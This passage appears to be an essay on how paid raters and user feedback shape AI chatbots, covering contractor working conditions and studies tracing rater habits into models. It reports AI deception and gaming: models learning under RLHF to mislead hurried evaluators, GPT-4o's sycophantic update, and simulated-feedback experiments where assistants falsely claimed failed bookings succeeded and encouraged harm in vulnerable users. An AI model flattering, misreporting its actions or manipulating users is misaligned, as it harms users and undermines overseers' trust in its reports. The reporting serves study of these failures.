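Some contractors review other contractors' work to catch AI use. They are not allowed to use detection software, which one document calls unreliable, or any AI of their own, including Grammarly and machine translation. They look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and tasks finished very quickly. They must not explain themselves to the people they suspect: "It is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for."

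Hiding the criteria makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for an honest contractor to answer a false accusation. There could be many false accusations. Suppose that 5% of ten thousand contractors use AI, and that reviewers spot 80% of them but also wrongly suspect 5% of everyone else. They would catch 400 people who used AI and suspect 475 who didn't. One contractor said that when colleagues post an example and ask "Is this AI?", the answer is usually yes, but people post the examples that already look suspicious, and the answer is only another contractor's opinion.

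The checks could also affect the ratings. A fast, honest worker who learns that speed looks suspicious might leave a finished task open for ten minutes, and one who writes fluent, tidy explanations might make them clumsier, though neither change would make the scores more accurate.

Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, which supplies people to rate ChatGPT-related material. Mercor told Cox that it hires experts for their judgement, that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. It did not explain how it confirms this. OpenAI had not answered Gizmodo's request for comment when Dellinger's article appeared. Both articles warn that models can get worse when trained on AI-written text, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) points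 out that the reporting does not prove this has happened to OpenAI's models.

### A rater who chose the worst answer

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and wanted to sabotage them. This person had felt guilty about the work at first, and now either paid no attention and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst reply. The contractor doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of others were also rating prompts.

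That is probably right for one person. If 299 raters choose the better reply 90% of the time and one always chooses the worse, the better reply still wins 89.7% of comparisons. But many prompts may get only one rating, and if it comes from the saboteur, no other rating offsets it. A company would also find it harder to detect a rater who alternated between random and bad choices than one who was wrong every time.

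This contractor is fairly close to a real example of Armstrong and Mindermann's perfectly bad planner, which had sounded hypothetical. Standard reward modeling would treat the contractor's bad choices as actual preferences.

### Two bad answers

Google's raters have worked under a wider range of conditions. In 2023 Dzieza interviewed a woman in Texas, whom he calls Anna. She talked all day to Sparrow, a chatbot from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and earned about $14 an hour, plus bonuses for high productivity. Each time she wrote something, Sparrow produced two replies and she chose the better one. She was supposed to consider accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness, and to check that Sparrow gave no medical or financial advice and didn't present itself as human.

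Often both replies were bad. "Even if they're both absolutely, ridiculously wrong," she said, she still had to pick one and explain why. Suppose one reply gets the date of a treaty wrong by a year and the other by a century. The rater picks the first, and the label doesn't record that it was also wrong. The seven-point scale in Project Lily avoids this, because a reviewer can give both replies a 1.

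Sparrow's developers also dealt with the problem by encouraging raters to write a better reply themselves. When both replies were bad, Anna did this about half the time. Writing takes longer than clicking, so if her productivity bonus depended on the number of replies she rated, it would have discouraged the most useful thing she did. Dzieza doesn't report how the company calculated the bonus.

Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told Dzieza that his team checked the rulebook against their own judgement by meeting every week to re-rate data and discuss ambiguous cases. Four of Sparrow's makers once debated whether it had assumed the gender of a user who wanted relationship advice. A rater in Texas working alone would have had to settle the point by instinct. In an early OpenAI project on summaries, the company's researchers agreed only 60% of the time on whether a summary was good, compared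 with the 50% expected by chance.

Some jobs had almost no rules. Another woman Dzieza interviewed, who worked for a different site, could rate a chatbot by any criteria she liked. She often asked it questions that had come up with her seven-year-old daughter, such as which dinosaur was the largest. Her ratings reflect a rater's own taste as closely as any in this field.

### Three minutes to check a dose

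By the summer of 2023, Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and six contract workers who rated its chatbot Bard told Bloomberg, in a report quoted by the technology site OSNews, that their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown. They assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. Their instructions were convoluted, and they could have as little as three minutes to audit an answer.

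Reading a 400-word answer takes more than a minute and a half, which leaves the rater less time than that to find a reliable source for the dose, read it and compare. A rater who can't finish the check still has to submit a rating, and must base it on how the answer looks. A wrong dose in a clear, confident paragraph looks much like a right one. Longer deadlines would help most with answers that a layperson can check, such as a dose printed on an official leaflet. They would help less with a question about state law, where the rater may not know which statute matters.

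Raters can also lack everyday cultural knowledge. Google once had workers in India label Reddit posts by emotion, without showing them the surrounding conversation. The data company Surge AI later had people familiar with American internet culture relabel the posts, and they judged 30% of the original labels wrong. The first group had labeled "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance. Surge sells labels, so it has an interest in finding fault with other people's, but the "annoyance" label is hard to defend.

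### GlobalLogic's raters

Much of the later work on Gemini, Bard's successor, went to GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten of its current and former workers for The Guardian in September 2025. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", hired for their specialist knowledge or writing skill.

One rater said her time limit for a task fell from 30 minutes to 15, although each reply ran to about 500 words. Reading the two replies she had to compare takes about four minutes, so her time for checking facts would have dropped from 26 minutes to 11. Another worker was first told that quality mattered more than speed, but supervisors soon asked why she took so long, and she recalled one telling her just to get the numbers done. She had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew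 little about.

Google's raters could once skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that Google had withdrawn this option. Raters were now to judge the parts they understood and add a note saying that they lacked the expertise. Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. This is fair, since a rater who knows no astrophysics can still tell whether an explanation of it is easy to follow. But if a developer trains on the scores without the notes, an admitted guess counts as much as an expert's judgment.

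GlobalLogic also gave the same replies to more than one rater and held meetings when their ratings differed. One worker told Bansal that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the answer. If two raters each independently choose the better of two replies 70% of the time, they are both right 49% of the time, both wrong 9% of the time, and disagree 42% of the time. If the more forceful rater always prevails, that rater is right in half of the disagreements, so the final answers are right 49 + 21 = 70% of the time, the same as with a single rater and no meeting.

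If the rater with the better evidence always won instead, the answers would be right 91% of the time, so the meetings could be worth having. But even good meetings erase the record of disagreement. In the data, 42% of the cases are contested before the meeting and none are afterwards, so Siththaranjan and colleagues' method would find nothing.

In August 2025, as Bansal reported in Wired, GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 of the people who worked on Google's AI, in at least two rounds. Some had been protesting about pay and conditions, and two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes. Google said the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their working conditions. Internal documents seen by Wired suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system that could rate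 replies automatically. If so, the automatic ratings would reflect the raters' habits under a short deadline even after the raters had lost their jobs.

### What Google does with the ratings

Google has disputed that these people train Gemini. It told The Guardian that suppliers' raters provide external feedback, which Google combines with other data to measure how well its systems work, and that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms or models.

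This may well be accurate for the projects Google had in mind, but "directly" leaves room for indirect influence. If Google built ten versions of a chatbot and released the one with the highest ratings, users would get the version the raters liked most, even though no model was trained on the ratings. If the raters had three minutes each and preferred confident answers, the confident version would tend to win. Selecting among ten versions would have a much smaller effect than training against a reward model.

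The statement also doesn't describe all of Google's human feedback. Anna's choices were meant for training, and she read in one of Sparrow's replies that its creators had used RLHF. Google could clear up most of the uncertainty by listing which groups of raters supply training data and which only help evaluate finished models.

Time limits and pressure to agree probably shaped the ratings of GlobalLogic's workers more than personal taste did. The guidelines also influenced the ratings, but several workers found them changing too quickly to follow consistently. When a provider rewrites its guidelines every few weeks, its labels reflect several versions of its preferences, mixed with its raters' attempts to keep up.

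### xAI's tutors

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its raters unusually plain instructions about the views it wanted. In February 2025 Business Insider reported on a training document for these workers, whom xAI calls AI tutors and who help to train its chatbot, Grok. Tutors were to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in its answers. Grok was to avoid certain subjects, including racism, antisemitism and climate activism, unless a user raised them. One worker thought the aim was a version of ChatGPT for Donald Trump's political movement.

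A tutor who disagrees with these instructions can follow them anyway, quietly ignore them or leave. Only ignoring them puts the tutor's own politics into the data, and the tutor risks being fired for it. The ratings of tutors who comply reflect xAI's preferences, much as a Facebook moderator's decisions reflect Facebook's. The result may suit users who share Musk's politics, but nobody asked users what they preferred.

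OpenAI's rule against flattery and Google's rule that Sparrow should not give medical advice are also value judgements, but they attract less attention because fewer people object to them. xAI's instructions have the advantage that readers can see at once what the company wants and argue with it, although the document was internal and reached the public through the press. Musk had already been open about wanting a less "woke" chatbot.

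In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 tutors, roughly a third of the team, and announced that it would hire many more specialists in subjects such as science and finance. Specialists can catch errors that generalists can't, but expertise in finance doesn't protect against political instructions.

The company can also change Grok's views faster by editing the chatbot's standing instructions. In July 2025 it added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network, and xAI removed the line. No tutor had to rate anything for this change, so a shift in Grok's politics isn't enough to show what the tutors taught it.

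## Experiments that trace raters' judgements into models

To trace a habit from raters to a model, a researcher has to find it in the raters' labels and in a model trained on them, then show that the model would not have had it without those labels. AI companies could do this with data they already hold. Outside researchers can usually do only part of it, because few of the labels behind commercial chatbots are public. Their best-known studies date from 2019 to 2024 and tested models that are long out of date, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 have re-examined the conclusions.

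### Dialect and the "offensive" label

The most complete trace concerns classifiers for abusive posts. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied two collections of tweets that online crowdworkers had labelled. Raters had sorted about 25,000 tweets in one collection into hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the other into hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The researchers used each tweet's words to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Raters had more often labelled tweets with higher estimates as offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35).

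The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false alarms. Among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, the first classifier called 46% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The second classifier wrongly called 26% of the African American English tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of the white-aligned tweets.

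In all these cases the classifier applied the "offensive" label where its raters had seen no offence, because it had learned that certain words usually come with that label. Yet the first classifier's overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94%) than on white-aligned English (88%). This is probably because raters had marked most of the dialect tweets in that collection as offensive, so a classifier that nearly always predicted "offensive" would usually be right. A company that checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

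Some of this may come from how the tweets were chosen rather than from the raters. The smaller collection began with a search for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, and such a search also finds words that a community has reclaimed and uses harmlessly. The dialect tweets in the collection may therefore have been unusual. But Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets, so one unusual collection can't be the whole explanation.

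Sap and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. With no extra information, workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33% when workers were told the dialect, and to 30% when they were told to consider the author's likely race. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that a few sentences of instruction can change what raters record. It doesn't show how much of that change would reach a model, because Sap and colleagues report no classifier trained on the new labels.

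### Forty contractors and InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of raters shaping a chatbot. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers to users' prompts and ranked the software's answers, four to nine at a time. OpenAI used their work to train GPT-3 further, and contractors preferred the new model's answers to the original's 85% of the time. The two models had the same architecture and differed only in the added training on human data, so the contractors' work changed the model.

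It is harder to tell whose preferences the work contained. The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If each of them independently gave some shared "correct" answer most of the time, that rate would mean departing from it in about one comparison out of six. Some of those departures would be slips or near-ties, and the rest would be personal judgement. (For an earlier project on summaries, the paper puts agreement between OpenAI's researchers at 73%. Dzieza's figure of 60%, for what seems to be the same project, is much lower.)

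OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT had picked up its raters' quirks. It divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and checked the predictions against the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of their own raters 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so the models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing when predicting the choices of people whose labels they had never seen. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

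So the model did not depend much on any one rater's taste. But the new contractors came from the same hiring platforms and presumably read the same instructions. The test therefore can't distinguish a taste most people share from a rule OpenAI gave every contractor.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge several influences on their models in a section headed "Who are we aligning to?" The contractors' choices depended on their instructions and on being paid, and the researchers wrote those instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers also had an influence because they supplied most of the prompts, and they came from a waiting list that had started with the company's employees. The paper adds that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The dating sites' operators faced the same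 conflict between what the business wanted and what its users wanted.

The paper also describes a case in which contractors probably taught the model a habit OpenAI did not want by following its written instructions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, and listed outcomes from cracking to obliteration. The researchers suspect that this hedging came partly from their instruction to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about uncertainty. The contractors may have rewarded any answer that hedged, and the reward model would have learned to do the same.

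### Whose opinions?

A year later, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They compared the probability a model gave to each option with the share of people in each of 60 groups who had chosen it. A perfect match scores 1. On a question with four ordered options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", a model whose answers are all one step away from a group's scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

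The table gives the average scores of an OpenAI model without human feedback, davinci, and a later one with it, text-davinci-003.

| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The earlier model's answers were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes, and the later model's to those of liberals and people with high incomes. Although Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, the later model was further from every group in the table, and its distance from the liberal and wealthy groups grew the least. The distances grew mainly because the later model typically gave over 99% of the probability to a single option, such as approval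 of Joe Biden, whereas real groups are divided. This resembles the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues predicted.

The groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled the contractors described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. The data and raters behind OpenAI's commercial models are not public, so Santurkar and colleagues warn in a footnote against concluding that the contractors' politics ended up in the model.

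There are other reasons for caution. Many of the contractors lived in Southeast Asia, and a scale from American conservative to American liberal may describe their politics poorly. The vendors published incomplete descriptions of their models, so the two in the table may have differed in more than feedback. AI21's feedback-trained model gave much the same answers as its models without feedback. OpenAI chose contractors partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, and had them flag text that denigrates a protected class. Raters who applied those standards might have moved the model in a liberal direction whatever their own politics.

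*Pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is another possible cause. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models adapted from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing of all, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference labels.

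The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical labels and settings. Across many such words, the Llama versions favoured those about achievement, and the Gemma versions favoured those about relationships. The gap narrowed as the number of labels grew, and the two were close after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Models from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's pair still differed after more than 630,000, though that team's method may preserve more of the original model.

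Two companies could therefore buy the same labels from the same raters and end up with models that have different values. The experiments used small models and mostly one-word answers, so the differences in a full conversation could be smaller or larger. But to attribute a model's opinion to raters, a researcher at least needs to compare models with the same pretraining. Christian and colleagues did this, but Santurkar and colleagues could not.

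A model's resemblance to a group of people is weak evidence that the group's judgements shaped it. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) treats each model as another rater and finds which human moderation raters it most resembles. On one dataset, a small Llama model came closest to men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural sphere, and a small Qwen model to men aged 18 to 30 from Arab cultures. These matches don't establish that Meta hired the first group or that Alibaba, Qwen's developer, hired the second.

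### Confident answers and hurried readers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how an answer's tone affects raters by generating answters with varying degrees of assertiveness and complexity. Raters preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted their marking of errors. Their overall preference scores also gave too little weight to whether an answer was factual and consistent. One would expect the same of Google's raters if they had three minutes to check a drug dose. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that training models on such scores makes them more assertive.

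Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a model's answers and programs before and after it received this training. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

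Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it raised evaluators' approval of their output by 6 to 14 percentage points. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task and from 47% to 70% in another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. After training, evaluators in the first version were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

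Evaluators in the reading task had good reason to try, since they earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training. But the passage was probably between 3,500 and 4,000 words long, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so paying for accuracy couldn't help much in the time allowed.

However, the hurried evaluators had no part in the training. For the reading task, the rewards came from a model fitted either to the judgements of people who had no time limit or to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. For the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed two simple tests, which Wen and colleagues chose because they resembled the checks people ran in a pilot study. The experiment is evidence that a model trained on imperfect approval can fool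 hurried people, but it doesn't show how hurried people's labels affect a model trained on them.

Even the first of these claims is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. In 86% to 88% of cases, the model being trained was given too little of the passage to work out the answer, so it could learn to sound convincing but rarely to answer correctly. When they reran one version of the task, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

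The three researchers then supplied the full passage to both models and switched to a newer Llama. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer Llama, accuracy stayed near chance, though the reward hacking did not return. They repaired only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests on people, so the trained model might still have become more persuasive when wrong. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended the missing passages as realistic, because human judges often have limited information too.

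That defence is stronger than it may sound, though the original paper didn't mention the missing passages. A GlobalLogic rater who has no medical training but is assigned a chemotherapy question is in much the same position as a reward model that wasn't given the passage. The repaired experiment suggests that training works when the rater or reward model can check the facts. The original experiment may show what happens when they can't, but confirming that would require a direct test with raters' own labels.

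### Where "delve" came from

Words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became far more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tested the popular explanation that these words are common in the English of the people who rate chatbots, for example in Nigeria. They searched samples of many national varieties of English and found none in which the words were especially frequent.

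They also showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts, with and without such words. Participants slightly preferred the versions without them, but the difference could have been due to chance. They clearly disliked abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence. By then, many people had heard that the word was a sign of AI writing, so the test could not establish what raters thought of it in 2022.

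In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. The first had only been pretrained, while the second had received further training, including on human feedback. The second version used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the first. Juzek and Ward then made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, but one abstract in each pair contained many of the words the second version favoured. To imitate a typical workforce of raters, they recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa.

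Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. This preference is small, but across 4,039 ratings it is unlikely to be due to chance. A reward model fitted to it would score that abstract higher by ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.1. Under the formula for the travel company's assistant, a difference of 0.1 would make a word 29 times as common only if the penalty for departing from the starting model were as low as about 0.03. Such a weak penalty is possible, but other causes could easily have contributed, such as the written examples that developers also use to train models.

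The word with the largest increase was "nuanced", but participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word. Juzek and Ward removed any abstract with one of the 21 most notorious words, so the experiment did not test "delve". In the only direct test of "delve" so far, people disliked it.

Juzek and Ward leave open whether such preferences come from the raters' age, location or dialect, or from the job itself. A rater skimming an unfamiliar abstract may take a word like "underscore" as a sign of quality. If so, rushed raters anywhere would make the same choice, and blaming African English would be wrong and unfair. Giving the same raters the same pairs with and without a tight deadline could test this.

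### Raters' bias or the client's instructions?

These experiments look for the raters' own habits in the data. Drawing on fieldwork among data workers and the companies that employ them, Miceli and Posada (2022) argue in *The Data-Production Dispositif* that the client's categories matter far more. (The French term "dispositif" means a network of institutions, rules and tools through which power works.) Clients use their instructions to impose ready-made ways of interpreting and sorting data, mainly for profit. Managers at contractor firms, or algorithms on labour platforms, oversee the work. In poor regions that depend on this work, workers have little choice but to obey and not ask questions.

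If this is right, hiring a more diverse group of raters would change very little, because workers who don't follow the instructions are corrected or lose their jobs. Facebook's moderators, who lost points whenever they disagreed with an auditor, fit this description well, and so do xAI's tutors.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), distinguishes three roles that raters can have. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or decide with some authority as representatives of the public. Checking raters against the designers' own answers is a sign of the first role. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers, so it treated an independent opinion more as an error than as a contribution. Miceli and Posada in effect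 claim that most raters have the first role, whatever the company says about human values.

To distinguish between the two views, a company could recruit two groups of raters with different backgrounds, give half of each group one set of instructions and the other half another, and train a copy of the same pretrained model on each of the four resulting sets of labels. The models should differ mainly by instructions if Miceli and Posada are right, and mainly by rater group if raters' own habits matter more. None of the studies here ran the whole experiment, but several ran part of it.

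Studies that varied the raters mostly support Miceli and Posada. InstructGPT's reward models lost less than three percentage points of accuracy when predicting the preferences of raters they had not learned from. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better action in a range of scenarios, and their tendencies were consistent across the demographic groups recorded, although most of them lived in the United States or Britain. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found no relevant link between raters' backgrounds and their labels, but notes that other researchers have found some. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that a Llama model trained to predict individual raters' labels did no better when given their demographic details.

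Individual raters can still differ widely within a demographic group. Comparing groups also won't reveal a habit that every group shares, such as preferring confident answers.

Evidence from varying the instructions is mixed. Telling crowdworkers about a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race cut the share of tweets they thought could offend someone by about a quarter. *AIR* (2025) varied an AI rater's method, including whether it received detailed guidelines. Models trained on the resulting labels averaged between 40.7 and 42.7 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 34.0 before training, and one of the simplest methods did best. But the benchmarks measure ability rather than values, and an AI rater isn't influenced by fear of losing its job, as human raters may be.

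Miceli and Posada's account is weakest at explaining habits that no client seems to have asked for. Probably no one instructed raters to penalise African American English, to overlook errors in confident answers or to prefer the word "underscore". Miceli and Posada could reply that a client who leaves dialect out of the instructions has also made a choice. That is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't help predict the labels, because the client can't tell from its own instructions what raters will do in cases they don't cover.

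Both views also assume that a label expresses somebody's judgement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random inconsistency would mostly cancel out, but they found that it was skewed in particular directions. Juzek and Ward had a similar problem with inattentive participants, and excluded 158 of their 400 for failing checks that told them which button to click.

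The two views can mostly be reconciled. Where a client gives a clear rule and checks that raters follow it, the rule probably determines the label. OpenAI's contractors seem to have favoured hedging because the company told them to reward humility, while Hosking and colleagues' raters preferred assertive answers. Where the rule is vague, or nobody can check the work in time, raters fall back on habits and shortcuts. This explanation fits the evidence on labels fairly well, but hardly anyone has tested it on models.

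### How far each trace goes

| Habit | In raters' labels | In models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging African American English | Strong, in several datasets | Strong, in classifiers trained on those labels | Shown |
| Following users' instructions | Strong | Strong, compared with GPT-3 | Shown, but raters' taste and OpenAI's rules are mixed |
| Hedging | Suspected by OpenAI | A known fault of InstructGPT | Plausible, and probably due to a written rule |
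| Confident tone | Strong | Preliminary | Plausible |
| Overused words | Slight | Strong, in Llama | Plausible, except for "delve" |
| Liberal opinions | Labels not public | Clear, in OpenAI's older models | Confounded by pretraining and written rules |
| Persuasive wrong answers | Hurried raters' labels not used | Disputed | Not shown |

The evidence is strongest in the simplest case, a classifier that learns its categories from labelled tweets, because it has few other sources for what counts as offensive. A chatbot learns from vast amounts of other text before any rater sees its answers, so the same kind of evidence supports a much weaker conclusion. This difference will probably matter more as developers rely on larger pretrained models for moderation too.

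None of these experiments varied how raters were paid. Juzek and Ward paid about $15 an hour and note that they could not ethically reproduce the conditions in which many raters work. Wen and colleagues paid for accuracy throughout. The claim that pay rules affect a model's behaviour therefore still rests on theory and on cases such as Evorus, whose researchers never changed the points to see what the classifier would learn. A company with thousands of raters could test this in a few weeks by paying a random half by the hour and the rest by the task, then training the same model separately on each half's labels.

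## Remedies: user feedback, better pay rules, AI raters and disclosure

Without such an experiment, nobody outside the companies can say how much a better pay rule would improve a chatbot. One way around the problem is to ask users what they want instead of asking raters. ChatGPT collects this feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and in April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on it to the training of GPT-4o.

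### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal replies written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning with several rewards, for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for its models. The April update added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

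The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. That night the company edited the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the main reward puts a candid reply 1 point ahead of a flattering one, while the thumbs data puts the flattering reply 2 points ahead. If the thumbs data has 10% of the weight, the candid reply leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, but at 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. OpenAI has not published its real weights. The thumbs data probably contributed, but measuring how much would require training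 a version of the update without it.

The tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. The company had no dedicated test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

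The paid testers were therefore a better guide to users' interests than the users' ratings. A user who has just heard that his business plan is brilliant will find it hard to notice that the praise is undeserved, while a tester who has read fifty such replies may spot it at once.

The timing of feedback matters too. OpenAI admitted in its first statement about the update, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users rate a reply when they read it, perhaps months before they find out whether the advice was good. Outcome labels, like those used for the customer-support assistant, partly avoid this problem, but most chatbot conversations have no outcome that the company can observe.

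OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. It did not abandon thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it considers often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

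### Models that learned whom to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails, which the user can't see. The simulated users tended to give a bad rating to an assistant that admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was claiming that bookings had succeeded, or trying to talk users out of the trip: "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

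Ignoring the thumbs-up and learning only from complaints would not have prevented this, because it was the complaints that punished honesty.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that supported them, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. Most real people would probably not approve of such replies, so the researchers repeated the training with only 2% of users doing so. Background notes about each user hinted at who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave nearly everyone else sensible advice.

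Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the model scored the same as before training. In April 2025, 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users was ten million people.

A commercial chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has something like those background notes. OpenAI saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters offer some protection, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply. It can therefore exploit only the weaknesses that raters share.

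The researchers also tried two fixes. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better. Using another AI to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better and stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant then did more to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

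The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. It is good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not that this has happened in any product. The conditions for such manipulation are ordinary, though. Real users often can't see what an assistant has done on their behalf, and some like to hear that a bad idea is a good one.

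### Paying raters for honest answers

Raters can check things that users can't or don't, if they are rewarded for doing so. The simplest way to reward them is to hide questions with known answers among the real ones and pay a bonus for getting those right. If a tenth of a rater's questions have known answers and she can't tell which, she has a reason to take care over all of them. This works for factual questions, such as the date of a treaty, but not for questions like which of two messages of condolence is kinder. The "known" answer there is the company's opinion, so the rater is again predicting what an auditor would say, as Facebook's moderators were.

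*Peer prediction* doesn't require known answers. The company pays a rater according to how much more often they agree with a colleague than they would by chance. In a simple version, it pays each rater a dollar when the two agree about the same pair of replies, and takes back a dollar when their answers about two unrelated pairs agree.

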